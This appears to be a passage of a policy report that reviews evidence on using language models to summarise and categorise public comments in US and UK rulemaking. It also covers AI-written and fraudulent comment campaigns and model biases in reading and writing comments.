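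Agencies' responses to comments also suggest that proportions are a poor guide. *Who Gets Heeded?* compared proposed and final EPA rules to see which individual requirements the agency had revised. The EPA revised 62% of the requirements that drew at least one opposing comment and 68% of those that drew at least one supporting comment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the EPA had been counting votes, it should have revised requirements more often in response to opposition than support. Even an accurate summary of the balance of opinion would therefore be of little help to staff in working out which requirements need to change.

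Newer measures from the parliamentary researchers come closer to what the law requires. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) map the arguments for and against each provision of a proposal, first in the debate and then in the summary, and compare the two maps. One measure compares the share of arguments that favor each provision. Others check whether a provision that faced more opposition than support in the debate also does in the summary.

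The paper's illustration shows how a summary can leave out a minority argument. In the invented debate, a quarter of the arguments about one provision favor it. The shorter of two summaries, which the paper presents as much the more faithful, omits the only argument in favor. It still gets full marks on the measures of balance because the provision remains unpopular. Drawing the maps is also difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified whether one statement supported, attacked or was unrelated to another in 74% of pairs, and human experts agreed with one another only about 77% of the time.

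The closest thing to a test of whether summaries leave out points uses letters about environmental reviews. In *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines*, Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) describe a tool they built, CommentNEPA, which extracts the concerns in each letter, supports them with quotations and sorts them into categories. They ran it without human feedback on 1,616 letters from four past reviews. Experts had already marked the substantive passages in those letters.

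The experts had also marked about 74% of the sentences the tool quoted. But the tool quoted only 23% of all the sentences they had marked, and it found only half of the categories they had assigned to each letter. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because the tool picked the best quotations for each concern, while some experts marked long passages to be safe. If an expert marked eight sentences about groundwater and the tool quoted two of them, it would score 25% without having lost the point. The 23% therefore can't be read as the share of arguments the tool captured. A more useful finding is that the tool quoted a smaller share of the marked sentences in longer letters, which matters for the engineer's letter, where the warning is on page five of six.

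No published benchmark seems to measure how often a summary loses a legally significant point. A major obstacle is identifying those points. DeliberationBank could rely on ordinary participants because everyone is an authority on their own opinion. But recognizing that a test method fails at −25°C takes technical knowledge, and deciding whether the agency must respond takes legal judgment. Language models can't simply supply the labels either, since Najera and colleagues found that they disagree with one another about comments in a federal docket.

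Agencies' own responses could provide some of the labels. Spangher and colleagues have created more than 200,000 links between responses in final rules and the comments they address. Their benchmark uses this collection to test comments written by models, but they suggest also testing how accurately summarizers convey each group's concerns. However, labels taken from agency responses would miss any significant comment that staff had overlooked.

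Significant comments may also be rare, so a test on one docket proves little. A summarizer that misses one significant comment in 20 would have about a 60% chance of catching all the significant comments in a docket with ten. Researchers would need labeled comments from many dockets to tell that summarizer from a perfect one.

Court rulings offer labels that don't depend on what the agency noticed. When a court decides that an agency failed to answer a significant comment, the ruling identifies the comment and explains why it mattered. Researchers could run a summarizer on the original docket and check whether the summary includes the comment's point. There are few such rulings, though, and a model may have been trained on text about the famous ones, which would make the point easier for the model to find than it was for the agency.

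## Tests of AI categorization on real consultations

The most direct way to test a comment-reading tool is to compare its labels with those of people who have read the same comments. Researchers and the British government have done this with real consultations. Interpreting their results requires a human baseline, which is how often two people agree with each other, because human readers also disagree and miss things. If two employees assign the same themes to only 65% of comments, a tool that matches one of them 65% of the time performs about as well as a colleague.

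### Four models on a federal docket

Najera and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium on the 1,260 comments about what food stores must stock. In the first experiment, the models came up with their own themes. Each model ran five times, with five wordings of the same prompt. One wording was minimal, and another told the model that it was a senior policy analyst.

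All four models identified the comments' stances well, with average accuracy ranging from 93% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for Mistral on 150 comments that the researchers had labeled. But Mistral sorted the docket into an average of 137 themes, while GPT-5.4 sorted it into an average of 237.

In the second experiment, the models chose from 17 categories that three experts had drawn up for an earlier study of the same docket. Stance accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. Theme accuracy was 70% for Gemini, 63% for GPT-5.4, 55% for Llama and 41% for Mistral. Mistral had the highest stance accuracy in the first experiment, so an agency choosing a model by that measure would have picked the worst of the four at identifying arguments.

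| How the models' labels for a comment compared | Own themes | 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement about stance | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The 1.4% probably exaggerates how differently the models read the comments. The models' labels for one comment that the researchers class as a deep disagreement include "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". An employee would see at once that these refer to much the same complaint.

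The 29.9% is more informative because every model chose from the same list. But the list has separate categories for food access, access to healthy food, nutrition and health, so some of the remaining disagreement is also between near-synonyms. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement rather than resolving it. A model must put a comment about both spoilage and cost under only one of them, so the results leave out the other.

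The choice of model affected the themes more than the wording of the prompt did. Lists of themes that one model produced from two prompts had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.03 for lists from two different models. Differences in vocabulary explain part of that gap, but an agency that switched models halfway through a docket could still find the same argument under two headings. The wording of the prompt also affected the number of themes, with GPT-5.4 producing 196 from one prompt and 288 from another.

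The study's human baseline is weak because the 150 labels represent only one reading of the comments. The researchers don't report how often a second person would have chosen the same category, so Gemini's 70% could be as good as another person's score or much worse.

### One comment with several fair readings

In one of the study's sample comments, a convenience store worker opposes the rule. The worker writes that the store stocks more fresh food than it used to, but also serves customers who don't use food benefits and want other things. The worker objects to having to display a set number of units of each product at all times, because perishable food will spoil.

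GPT-5.4 labeled this "small store burden", Llama and Mistral labeled it "small business impact", and Gemini labeled it "inventory waste". A human annotator, who hadn't seen those labels, wrote that the rules would restrict convenience stores' ability to operate. The researchers then gave the models' labels to the annotator and to each model, and allowed revisions. Mistral's label changed to "inventory requirements", Llama's to "practicality concerns" and the annotator's to "unworkable requirements for convenience stores". The researchers counted six distinct framings among the ten readings across both rounds.

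All of these labels are correct, since the burden falls on a small store, the harm is wasted food, and the cause is the fixed number of units. But they suggest different changes to the rule. An official who reads "small business impact" might think of exempting small stores, while one who reads "inventory waste" might think of a lower requirement for food that spoils. Scoring the labels against a single correct category would count most of them as errors.

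### Sending disagreements to people

Najera and colleagues propose using such disagreements to decide which comments people should read. In their audit, several models label every comment, and software sorts the comments into the four groups in the table above. Staff then read the comments the models still disagree on. The agency keeps each model's label instead of merging them into one, so that a reviewer can see the alternatives.

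The researchers tested the human review step on 40 comments, ten from each group. After seeing the models' labels, the annotator changed 21 of the 40 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched a framing that a model had suggested, and nine matched none. Seeing the models' labels therefore seems to have led the annotator to reconsider, but not simply to copy the models. The study didn't measure whether the revised labels were better.

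The counts also depend on how the researchers decided whether two labels meant the same thing. Software alone classed 50% of Llama's second-round labels as new framings, but the figure fell to 30% after the researchers merged similar groups by hand.

The audit could also require a lot of reading. Even with the 17 categories, the models disagreed about 883 of the 1,260 comments, so sending all of those to staff would save less than a third of the work. If staff read only the comments where the models chose three or four different themes or disagreed about stance, they would read 266, or 21%.

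Agreement between models is a bigger problem for minority arguments. All four models might reasonably label the engineer's letter in the ammonia docket "cost" and miss the freezer problem. Because the audit finds comments that are hard to classify, it would record a consensus on her letter, and nobody would open it.

All this evidence comes from one technical, repetitive docket and one annotator. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not apply to more polarizing rules.

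### How the British government scored Consult

Consult, the British government's tool, also sorts responses by theme. It first generates a list of themes for each consultation question, and officials can edit the list. A language model then assigns one or more of the themes to each response. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, has tested it on several live consultations.

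*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) tested Consult on a Scottish consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Six reviewers divided the responses among themselves, checked the themes Consult had assigned, and corrected them where necessary. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses.

The main measure in these tests is the F1 score, which combines two others. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also assigned, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

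F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer gives the engineer's letter two themes, installation cost and freezer testing, and the tool finds only installation cost. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, even though it missed the only point that could change the rule. The evaluators average these scores over all responses.

A later test used a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Two reviewers checked each of the first 17,000 answers, and one checked each of the rest. The team separately scored responses submitted through a campaign website.

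The third consultation in the table was a call for evidence on the water industry. Its scores come from the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

| Responses | Consult and people, F1 | Two people or groups, F1 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | 0.81 | An earlier, unpublished test |
| Water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Two groups of experts |
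| Disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | Pairs of reviewers in the first phase |
| Benefits campaign, first phase | 0.42 and 0.46 | 0.48 | Pairs of reviewers, same responses |
| Benefits campaign, second phase | 0.86 | None | One reviewer per response |

The government also announced that Consult had agreed with one or both groups of water experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison makes Consult look better than it is, because it's easier to match either of two groups than to match one particular group. For example, a third group of people that matched each of the others 55% of the time, and both at once 40% of the time, would match at least one of them 70% of the time (55 + 55 − 40) without being any better than they are. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison, and they show a smaller lead for Consult.

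### Reviewers who see the tool's answer first

In the disability benefits test, reviewers started from Consult's labels and edited them. Their final labels were closer to Consult's than to each other's. This design tends to produce that result whatever the quality of Consult's labels, but Incubator for AI concludes that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

Reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of the responses in the second phase. If two reviewers each did this independently and never made the same correction, they would agree completely with each other only on the responses neither had changed, which is 0.73 × 0.73, or 53%. Their agreement with Consult would be higher because each reviewer's labels differ from Consult's by one set of edits, but from the other reviewer's by two. The actual figure for pairs of reviewers was 65%, presumably because they often corrected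 the same responses in the same way. The 73% and 65% figures also come from different phases, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between.

The campaign responses are an exception. In the first phase, the reviewers agreed with each other slightly more than with Consult, even though they had started from its labels. That suggests they were making the same corrections, though the margins of error overlap. In the second phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score almost doubled to 0.86, but the test can't show whether the themes were better or the new reviewers accepted more of its labels.

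People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. The clearest evidence of how much this might matter comes from another British tool, which uses Google's Gemini models. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports blind tests, in which people labeled the responses without seeing the tool's output, and live pilots, in which researchers corrected the tool's labels.

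| Measure | Blind tests | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of human themes that the tool proposed | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement on assigning themes | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Anchoring may not explain the whole gap. The two kinds of test used different responses, and the department had upgraded its models before some of the pilots. Crowdsourced workers also helped label some responses in the blind tests, so those human labels may contain more mistakes. Still, an agency that wants to know how well a tool would perform without correction should give more weight to the blind results.

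Raw agreement is high in both columns because most themes don't apply to most responses. If a list has 20 themes and a response mentions two, a tool that assigns none at all still agrees with the reviewer on 18 out of 20, or 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With p at 0.93 and kappa at 0.71, c is about 0.76, so chance alone would produce agreement on roughly three-quarters of the decisions.

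On questions where the department had labels from more than one person, the tool generally agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. The department also cites a study by Kirsten and colleagues in which kappa between human researchers ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, with lower values for more complicated material. The blind result of 0.71 falls within that range.

### Arguments missing from the list of themes

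The Consult reviewers mostly corrected omissions. In the Scottish test they added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times, and in the benefits test they added 19,047 and removed 6,498. In blind tests, the Department for Transport's tool assigned unnecessary labels more often than it missed correct ones, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71. This is the safer error for an agency, because a reader can dismiss an unnecessary label in a few seconds, while a missing one can hide an argument.

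Both tools can assign only the themes on the list, so someone has to notice any argument the list leaves out. In the Scottish test, Consult could label a response "Other" if its argument didn't fit any theme. It used that label 47 times, while the reviewers' final labels included it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given".

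Not all of these were new arguments. Makinson and colleagues found that reviewers also used "Other" for responses that were simply negative, and sometimes by mistake. When the reviewers looked again, they often felt that the argument had been on Consult's first, longer list of themes and was dropped when the list was shortened. A tool could identify the engineer's freezer problem as a theme, then drop it while shortening the list, before anyone assigned a theme to her letter.

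In the benefits test, Consult had no "Other" option, but reviewers could choose "None of the above". They did so for 4.5% of second-phase responses, about 3,200. The evaluators reasonably take this low rate as reassurance that the list hadn't missed any common theme, but an official looking for unexpected arguments would want to start with those 3,200 responses.

The evaluators also checked whether the reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes by frequency. Themes moved by only half a place on average, but the check excluded every theme that applied to fewer than 5% of the answers to a question. In the ammonia docket, which has 804 distinct texts, the same check would exclude any argument made in 40 texts or fewer.

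Ranking can hide changes among common themes as well. On one Scottish question, Consult assigned the most common theme to 318 responses, but reviewers removed it from 84 of them, which moved the second theme into first place. The evaluators describe the top three themes as unchanged, which is true only if the order of the themes doesn't matter.

Incubator for AI checked whether Consult labelled responses from disabled people less accurately. Reviewers changed its labels on 27.0% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of responses from those who didn't, and they used "None of the above" equally often for both groups. This is good evidence about disabled respondents, but like the representativeness gaps in the benchmarks, it doesn't show whether a tool loses rare arguments.

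The Department for Transport's tool produces a separate list of "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter for policy. In the pilots, 90% of the 749 insights on the final list had been on the tool's original list. However, reviewers built the final list by editing the original one and reading a random sample of responses, so an insight that both the tool and the sample missed would not lower the 90% figure. The blind tests could have revealed such losses, but they covered only the main themes.

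The tool also discards some useful disagreement. It runs several models on each response and assigns a theme only if most of them select it, so it drops any theme that only one model selects. In the audit that Najera and colleagues propose, the same disagreement could send the response to a person. The department had hoped to use the models' confidence as a warning sign, but that confidence was almost total for every decision, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

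People working without AI also miss rare arguments. The department's guidance recommends reading 100 to 200 responses to draw up a list of themes, and a sample of that size would probably miss the engineer's letter. People might also find themes that the tool misses, and the tool might find themes that people miss. In the blind tests, half of the themes the tool proposed matched nothing on the human lists. Some of these may be real arguments that the human readers missed and others may be trivial or invented, but the department didn't check.

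These tests also provide little evidence about long comments. Most of the British responses were short answers to set questions. In the benefits test, even the answers that took reviewers more than a minute averaged 70 words. A six-page letter contains more arguments and doesn't follow the agency's questions.

The water industry review had both kinds. The UK government announced that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts needed only 22 hours to check the results. In 22 hours, experts could check about 4,000 responses at around 20 seconds each, the typical pace in the other two tests. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the review, reported that four campaigns supplied 96% of the responses, and that it analyzed two of the campaigns separately because they didn't follow its questionnaire. It used Consult for written answers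 to its questions. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and other organizations, which most resemble the engineer's letter.

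## AI-written comments and how AI readers treat them

The tests described so far measure how well a tool sorts comments, regardless of who wrote them. Commenters also use language models, so an agency may not know how many people the comments in a docket represent. A model that reads the comments may also treat text written by another model differently from text written by a person.

### Fake comments before ChatGPT

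The largest known fraud in a federal docket took place in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021).

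Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favor of repeal. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million fake comments against it. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million fake comments opposing repeal, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. The industry campaign hired marketing firms, which copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million, but the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

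The industry group paid about 50 cents for each fake comment. Much of that money presumably went to names rather than writing, so a language model might not have saved the group much. But it would have made the fraud harder to find. Schneier (2021), a security expert, pointed out that the scheme was discovered because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI could produce huge numbers of comments that seem genuine.

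The FCC was also unusually exposed. Participants in an expert discussion attributed this to how the commission interpreted the law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Summary* (2024). The commission accepted every comment, even apparent spam, and allowed anonymous and bulk submissions. Regulations.gov has since received large campaigns, but none on that scale.

According to internal documents, the industry campaign hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover". The FCC repealed the rules, but few of the comments appear in its reasoning. The FCC cited individual comments by number, which is uncommon, and a member of Spangher's team had earlier recovered about 1,200 links between those comments and the FCC's responses.

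Two years later, in October 2019, Weiss tried the same thing with a language model for *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. Over four days, a program submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on Idaho's request to depart from the usual Medicaid rules. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments on the federal website. Weiss then stopped the program and withdrew the comments.

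Weiss also asked 108 people, recruited online, to tell some of these comments from human ones. They had practiced on easier examples, but they classified only 49.63% of the model's comments correctly, about the same as guessing. Agency staff might do better, since they know the subject and see the comments together, where repeated phrasing is easier to notice. But he used the smallest version of GPT-2, about an eighth the size of the smallest model in the Transportation Department's fuel-economy prototype, and later models write far better.

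Some of the comments described personal experiences the model had made up. This is a more serious problem for an agency than invented opinions. Comments aren't votes, so a thousand extra opinions should change little, but an agency may reasonably rely on someone's account of losing health coverage.

### How many comments are AI-written

Nobody seems to have measured the share of AI-written comments across federal dockets. Spangher and colleagues have one of the largest collections, but their software doesn't flag AI-written text.

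The number of comments is a poor guide to how many were written with AI. In *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026), Marcum and Paine calculate that Regulations.gov published about 279,000 rulemaking comments a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. The number grew because very large, mobilized responses to a few dockets became more common, not because agencies opened more dockets. Most of the second period came before ChatGPT, so organizers evidently didn't need language models to produce this growth.

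Until September 2026, even the count of comments received was unreliable, because anyone could inflate it on Regulations.gov, as Marcum and Haddad (2026) explain in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*. When they tested this on one docket, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal by the White House budget office, OMB, to change the rules for federal grants, but the true number was about 164,000.

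Researchers can also run comments through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Two such checks gave very different results. Technology Policy Institute staff ran 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through a detector called Pangram, which classed 131 as fully human, two as fully AI-generated and 11 as mixed. Claude wrote the post that reports these results, *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*. If Pangram wrongly labels even one human text in 100 as AI-generated, it would make one or two such mistakes in 144 comments on average, so there may have been no fully AI-written comments.

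One of the mixed filings, from the satellite company Embratel, varied between sections in a way that a single label for the whole document would hide. Pangram found almost no AI text in the opening sections on foreign ownership and surety bonds, but scored most of the later sections on technical and reporting rules above 50%. The institute suggests that lawyers wrote the core of the filing and used a model for the more routine parts.

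The other check covered comments that the Education Department collected in 2025 before negotiating new rules on student aid. Lambert (2026) reports in *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes* that a detector flagged 215 of 707 comments as probably AI-written. Lambert works for Originality.ai, which sells the detector. The company excluded 417 comments with fewer than 100 words. If people wrote all of those, the AI-written share falls from 30% to 19%.

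Lambert also warns that AI-written comments were concentrated in important topics, because 84% of the comments flagged as AI-written mentioned eligibility. But that is not the share of eligibility comments that a model wrote, and if 84% of the human comments also mentioned eligibility, there would be no concentration. The flagged comments were also longer, averaging 250 words against 185, and a longer comment is more likely to contain any given keyword.

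Both results could be roughly right. Industry groups and their lawyers wrote most of the FCC filings, while the student-aid docket probably drew more people without legal help. The two checks also used different detectors, and neither included comments of known authorship. The Technology Policy Institute acknowledges that large amounts of AI text are more likely in dockets with mass comment campaigns, which its two proceedings lacked.

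News reports suggest such campaigns are spreading. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a June Bloomberg article reporting that energy projects and environmental rules have drawn large numbers of comments, "often generated with the help of automation tools and artificial intelligence". Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated.

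In the best-known example, the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regional air regulator in Southern California, received more than 20,000 emails in 2025 opposing a proposal to reduce the use of gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had used an AI-powered advocacy platform, and that a few of the supposed senders told the district they hadn't written the emails. These denials show that there was a problem, but not how many of the emails were false.

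Not every suspicious campaign involves AI. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in Ohio and elsewhere, but does not attribute them to a language model.

### Why varied wording weakens deduplication

Deduplication compares words rather than meaning, so it treats letters that a model has rewritten for each sender as independent comments. *Public Engagement on Rule Making in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a slide deck by Matthew Jensen of the University of Oklahoma, reports that before chatbots became common, his team built a duplicate detector with over 90% accuracy, compared with 85% to 87% for existing methods. He writes that generative AI then "changed everything". Commercial chatbots can now produce 10,000 unique comments in a couple of minutes. The accuracy figures are for duplicates like those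 in the FCC docket, so they don't show how well the detector would work on AI-written comments.

In the invented ammonia docket, only Campaign E used a language model. If all five campaigns had used one, all 10,000 comments might have remained after deduplication instead of 804. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 1,670 hours instead of 134.

Varied wording also makes it harder to tell how organized a response is. Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB’s Federal Financial Assistance Rule* analyzes about 51,000 comments on the grant proposal. It puts opposition at 94% and form letters at 16%, and concludes that the opposition was overwhelmingly grassroots. That may well be true, but if the analysis identified form letters by their wording, the other 84% would include any letters a model had rewritten for each sender.

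A language model can partly solve this problem by recognizing the same argument in different words and putting Campaign E's 300 letters under one theme. But grouping by meaning could also put the engineer's letter under "installation cost". AI-written campaigns therefore give agencies a stronger reason to use language models, while making agencies more dependent on grouping, the step most likely to lose a minority argument.

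### Fraud and help with writing

An AI-written comment can be honest. Suppose a warehouse worker who speaks little English tells a chatbot about an ammonia leak, checks the letter it drafts and sends it under his own name. The agency learns something true from someone the rule affects. If a campaign sends a similar letter under his name without asking him, that is fraud, even if a person wrote the whole letter.

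The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Will ChatGPT Break Notice and Comment for Regulations?* (2023) makes much the same distinction. People and organizations may use tools to write comments that represent their views, and the agency's job is to consider the issues they raise. Campaign platforms complicate this, because someone who sends a letter without reading it has agreed to something, but perhaps not to every argument in the letter. The same has always been true of people who sign form letters. The problem is worse when a model writes a new letter for each sender, because the organizer may not have read the letter either.

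A detector can't make this distinction. It would probably flag the worker's letter and might pass the fake comments from 2017, which didn't come from a language model. Jensen warns that false positives could remove legitimate comments. People who need help with writing would probably lose the most if an agency discarded whatever a detector flagged.

There is some evidence that language models help people write comments. For *Whose voice counts?* (2026), Arsenault and Kreps had people write mock comments on a policy proposal, some with a language model and some without. The model made writing significantly easier for people at every level of education, and the comments written with it scored consistently higher for quality. But it didn't improve people's understanding of the policy, and education remained the strongest predictor of understanding. A well-written comment is therefore weaker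 evidence than it used to be that its author understands the policy.

Arsenault and Kreps also say that language models could widen the gap between ordinary people and the well-resourced groups that have long dominated rulemaking. A trade association can give a model its own data and have a lawyer check the draft, while most individuals can do neither.

### What agencies do with comments

Spangher and colleagues' DOCKET study gives a sense of what a comment can achieve, and so what AI-written ones might affect. It covers 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. The results below exclude the 30.6 million comments sent to the FCC, which the researchers haven't yet matched to agency responses.

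The researchers used language models to break comments into claims, then linked the claims to provisions of the proposed rule and to the agency's responses. They could link about 18% of comments to a response. In the 558 dockets they chose for their benchmark, agencies responded to 54% of the groups of comments that addressed a specific provision, but to only 6.5% of all comments. When agencies responded, they agreed with the comment 25% of the time, partly agreed 11% and disagreed 35%.

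To see whether comments affected the text of rules, the researchers examined 1,000 comments, each paired with a related provision the agency had added or changed. In 14% of the pairs, the final rule used specific wording from the comment that wasn't in the proposal. In another 16%, the agency addressed the comment's concern in its own words. For example, a commenter on a plan to restrict some airspace pointed out that the restriction would be active on fewer than 36 days a year. The final rule limited it to 36 days.

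These percentages don't give the odds that a comment will change a rule, because every pair involved text that the agency had already decided to add or change. GPT-5 Mini also assigned the labels, though a human reviewer confirmed 80% of the borrowed-wording labels.

### What language models write about proposed rules

For the benchmark, the researchers gave five language models the provisions of each proposed rule and asked what claims commenters would make. They compared the answers, none of which went into a real docket, with the 43,371 claims people had made about those provisions. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. All five are older than the best models of late 2026, and the researchers gave the GPT-5 models little time to reason.

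The share of the models' claims that matched something a person had said ranged from 18% for GPT-5, the most capable of the five, to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. A claim without a match isn't necessarily bad, since a model might notice a flaw that everyone else missed. The models came much closer to human comments in style, and 65% to 80% of the stylistic features they used also appeared in real comments.

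The researchers also compared GPT-5 Mini's claims with people's by aim and type of argument:

| Claims that | GPT-5 Mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a change to the proposal | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Oppose it | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Support it | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Argue about procedure | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argue from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Argue from experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The task may explain part of the difference. The model had to attach each claim to a particular provision, which encourages suggestions for improving that provision. It also had no experience to draw on, and nobody had told it which side to take. A campaign against a rule would tell the model to oppose it, so the 5.1% doesn't mean that AI-written comments in real dockets are rarely hostile. The results apply better to someone who gives a chatbot the proposed rule and asks for a comment without adding anything of their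 own.

The models' comments were also spread more evenly. They addressed 78% to 99% of the provisions in a docket, while people's comments addressed 46% and concentrated on a few. An agency that reads comments partly to find out which provisions cause trouble would learn less from the models' comments. It might also have more to answer, since comments about specific provisions were the most likely to get a response.

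To find out whose side the models took, the researchers looked at pairs in which a model and a person made a point about the same thing:

Agreement = pairs on the same side / (pairs on the same side + pairs on opposing sides)

Four of the five models agreed least with labor unions, and the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, agreed least with expert organizations. GPT-4o Mini sided with the union in 38% of pairs that included one, compared with 57% for commenters overall. For GPT-5 the figures were 61% and 66%, a difference that could be due to chance.

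It's less clear that this bias is peculiar to models. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that other commenters also agree with unions less than with any other group, and that models agree with them even less. In an appendix, however, they conclude that models are no more opposed to unions than other commenters are. Their direct comparison between human commenters included only six pairs with a union comment, far too few to settle the question. They have better evidence that unions and models focus on different subjects. Three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models'.

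Telling a model to write as a union member hardly helped. It changed the side the model took much more than the arguments it made. In the ammonia docket, a model's letter in a worker's name might therefore support leak detectors without mentioning what happens on a night shift when an alarm fails. Giving GPT-5 facts from real comments on other rules worked better, raising its share of matching claims from 18% to 25%. This suggests that the models mostly lacked information, which a real person using a chatbot could supply.

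In a side experiment, the researchers found that about 16% of the claims in people's comments cited statutes, compared with 1% in a model's. When they told the model to ground its comments in law, its rate rose to 86%, but they think many of the citations were probably invented. An employee would have to look up each one, and a summarizer might repeat it without checking.

### When a model reads another model's text

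Several of the agency tools described earlier choose between passages, for example when they pick out substantive material or select points for a summary. If a model favors text that sounds like its own, AI-written comments could have an advantage.

Evidence from outside rulemaking suggests that language models prefer AI-written text. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between two products, two academic papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models consistently tended to choose the option that a model had described. Human judges showed less of this preference, which suggests that better writing doesn't fully explain it. The study included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

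Summarizing a docket also differs from choosing a product because a summarizer can report both arguments instead of picking one. Even if it prefers polished text, that matters little when an AI-written comment and a human one make the same point, because the point reaches the agency either way. Such a preference does harm when the two make different points and the summary has room for only one. The summary could then omit the engineer's warning on page five and include a fluent letter's point about monthly testing.

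AI-written comments could gain an advantage by being longer, even if the model does not favor AI-written text. In the student-aid docket, the detector flagged 30% of the comments it checked. Based on their average length, those comments contained about 37% of the words. A summarizer that gives more space to whatever takes up more of its input would overrepresent them relative to their number.

People may also favor AI-written text. Jensen reports that AI-written comments appeared more persuasive than human ones from Regulations.gov. Having an employee summarize the comments instead of a language model wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage.

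Spangher and colleagues also worry that a summarizer might turn whatever it reads into procedural arguments, so that the agency would receive "what the median lawyer would have said". However, they are extrapolating from what models write, and a model may accurately report a worker's experience even if it would never have generated that experience itself.

No published study seems to have tested whether summarizers favor AI-written comments in a rulemaking docket. A researcher could take a set of real comments, have a model rewrite half of them without changing the arguments, and check which arguments appear in the summary. Repeating the test with the other half rewritten would separate the effect of the writing from the strength of the arguments. Using one model to rewrite the comments and another to summarize them would also help, because a model might favor its own style without favoring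 AI text in general.

### How commenters react

Jensen also studied how duplicate comments and AI readers affect the public. He and his colleagues ran four online experiments with about 1,300 US citizens in total, using a copy of Regulations.gov with invented proposals. They did most of the research before the administration changed in January 2025.

In the first experiment, people read about a gun-control rule and could comment on it. Some saw duplicate comments in the docket. People whom Jensen classes as engaged commented anyway and became more confrontational, but the duplicates discouraged the much larger group who were merely aware of the issue. Large numbers of duplicates could therefore change who takes part, even if the agency ignores them. AI-written letters with varied wording might discourage fewer people, since readers may not notice that the letters belong to a campaign.

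The second experiment used the same proposal, but people were also told whether AI, an agency employee, or both together would evaluate the comments. Using both produced the most trust and the strongest sense of control mutuality, roughly the feeling that both the agency and the public have some influence.

In the third and fourth experiments, on immigration and transgender rights, people instead trusted the agency most when employees evaluated the comments without AI. This preference was strongest among people with high trust in others and in machines, who might have been expected to mind AI the least.

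The subject of the rule may explain the difference, but the experimental design also changed. Everyone in the later experiments saw obvious spam in the docket, but only some people in the second did. Jensen's slides don't give the size of any of these effects. He recommends pairing AI with a human operator as the most acceptable way to use it. This advice fits the results of the gun-control experiment better than those of the two that followed.

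## What administrative law asks of an agency that uses AI to read comments

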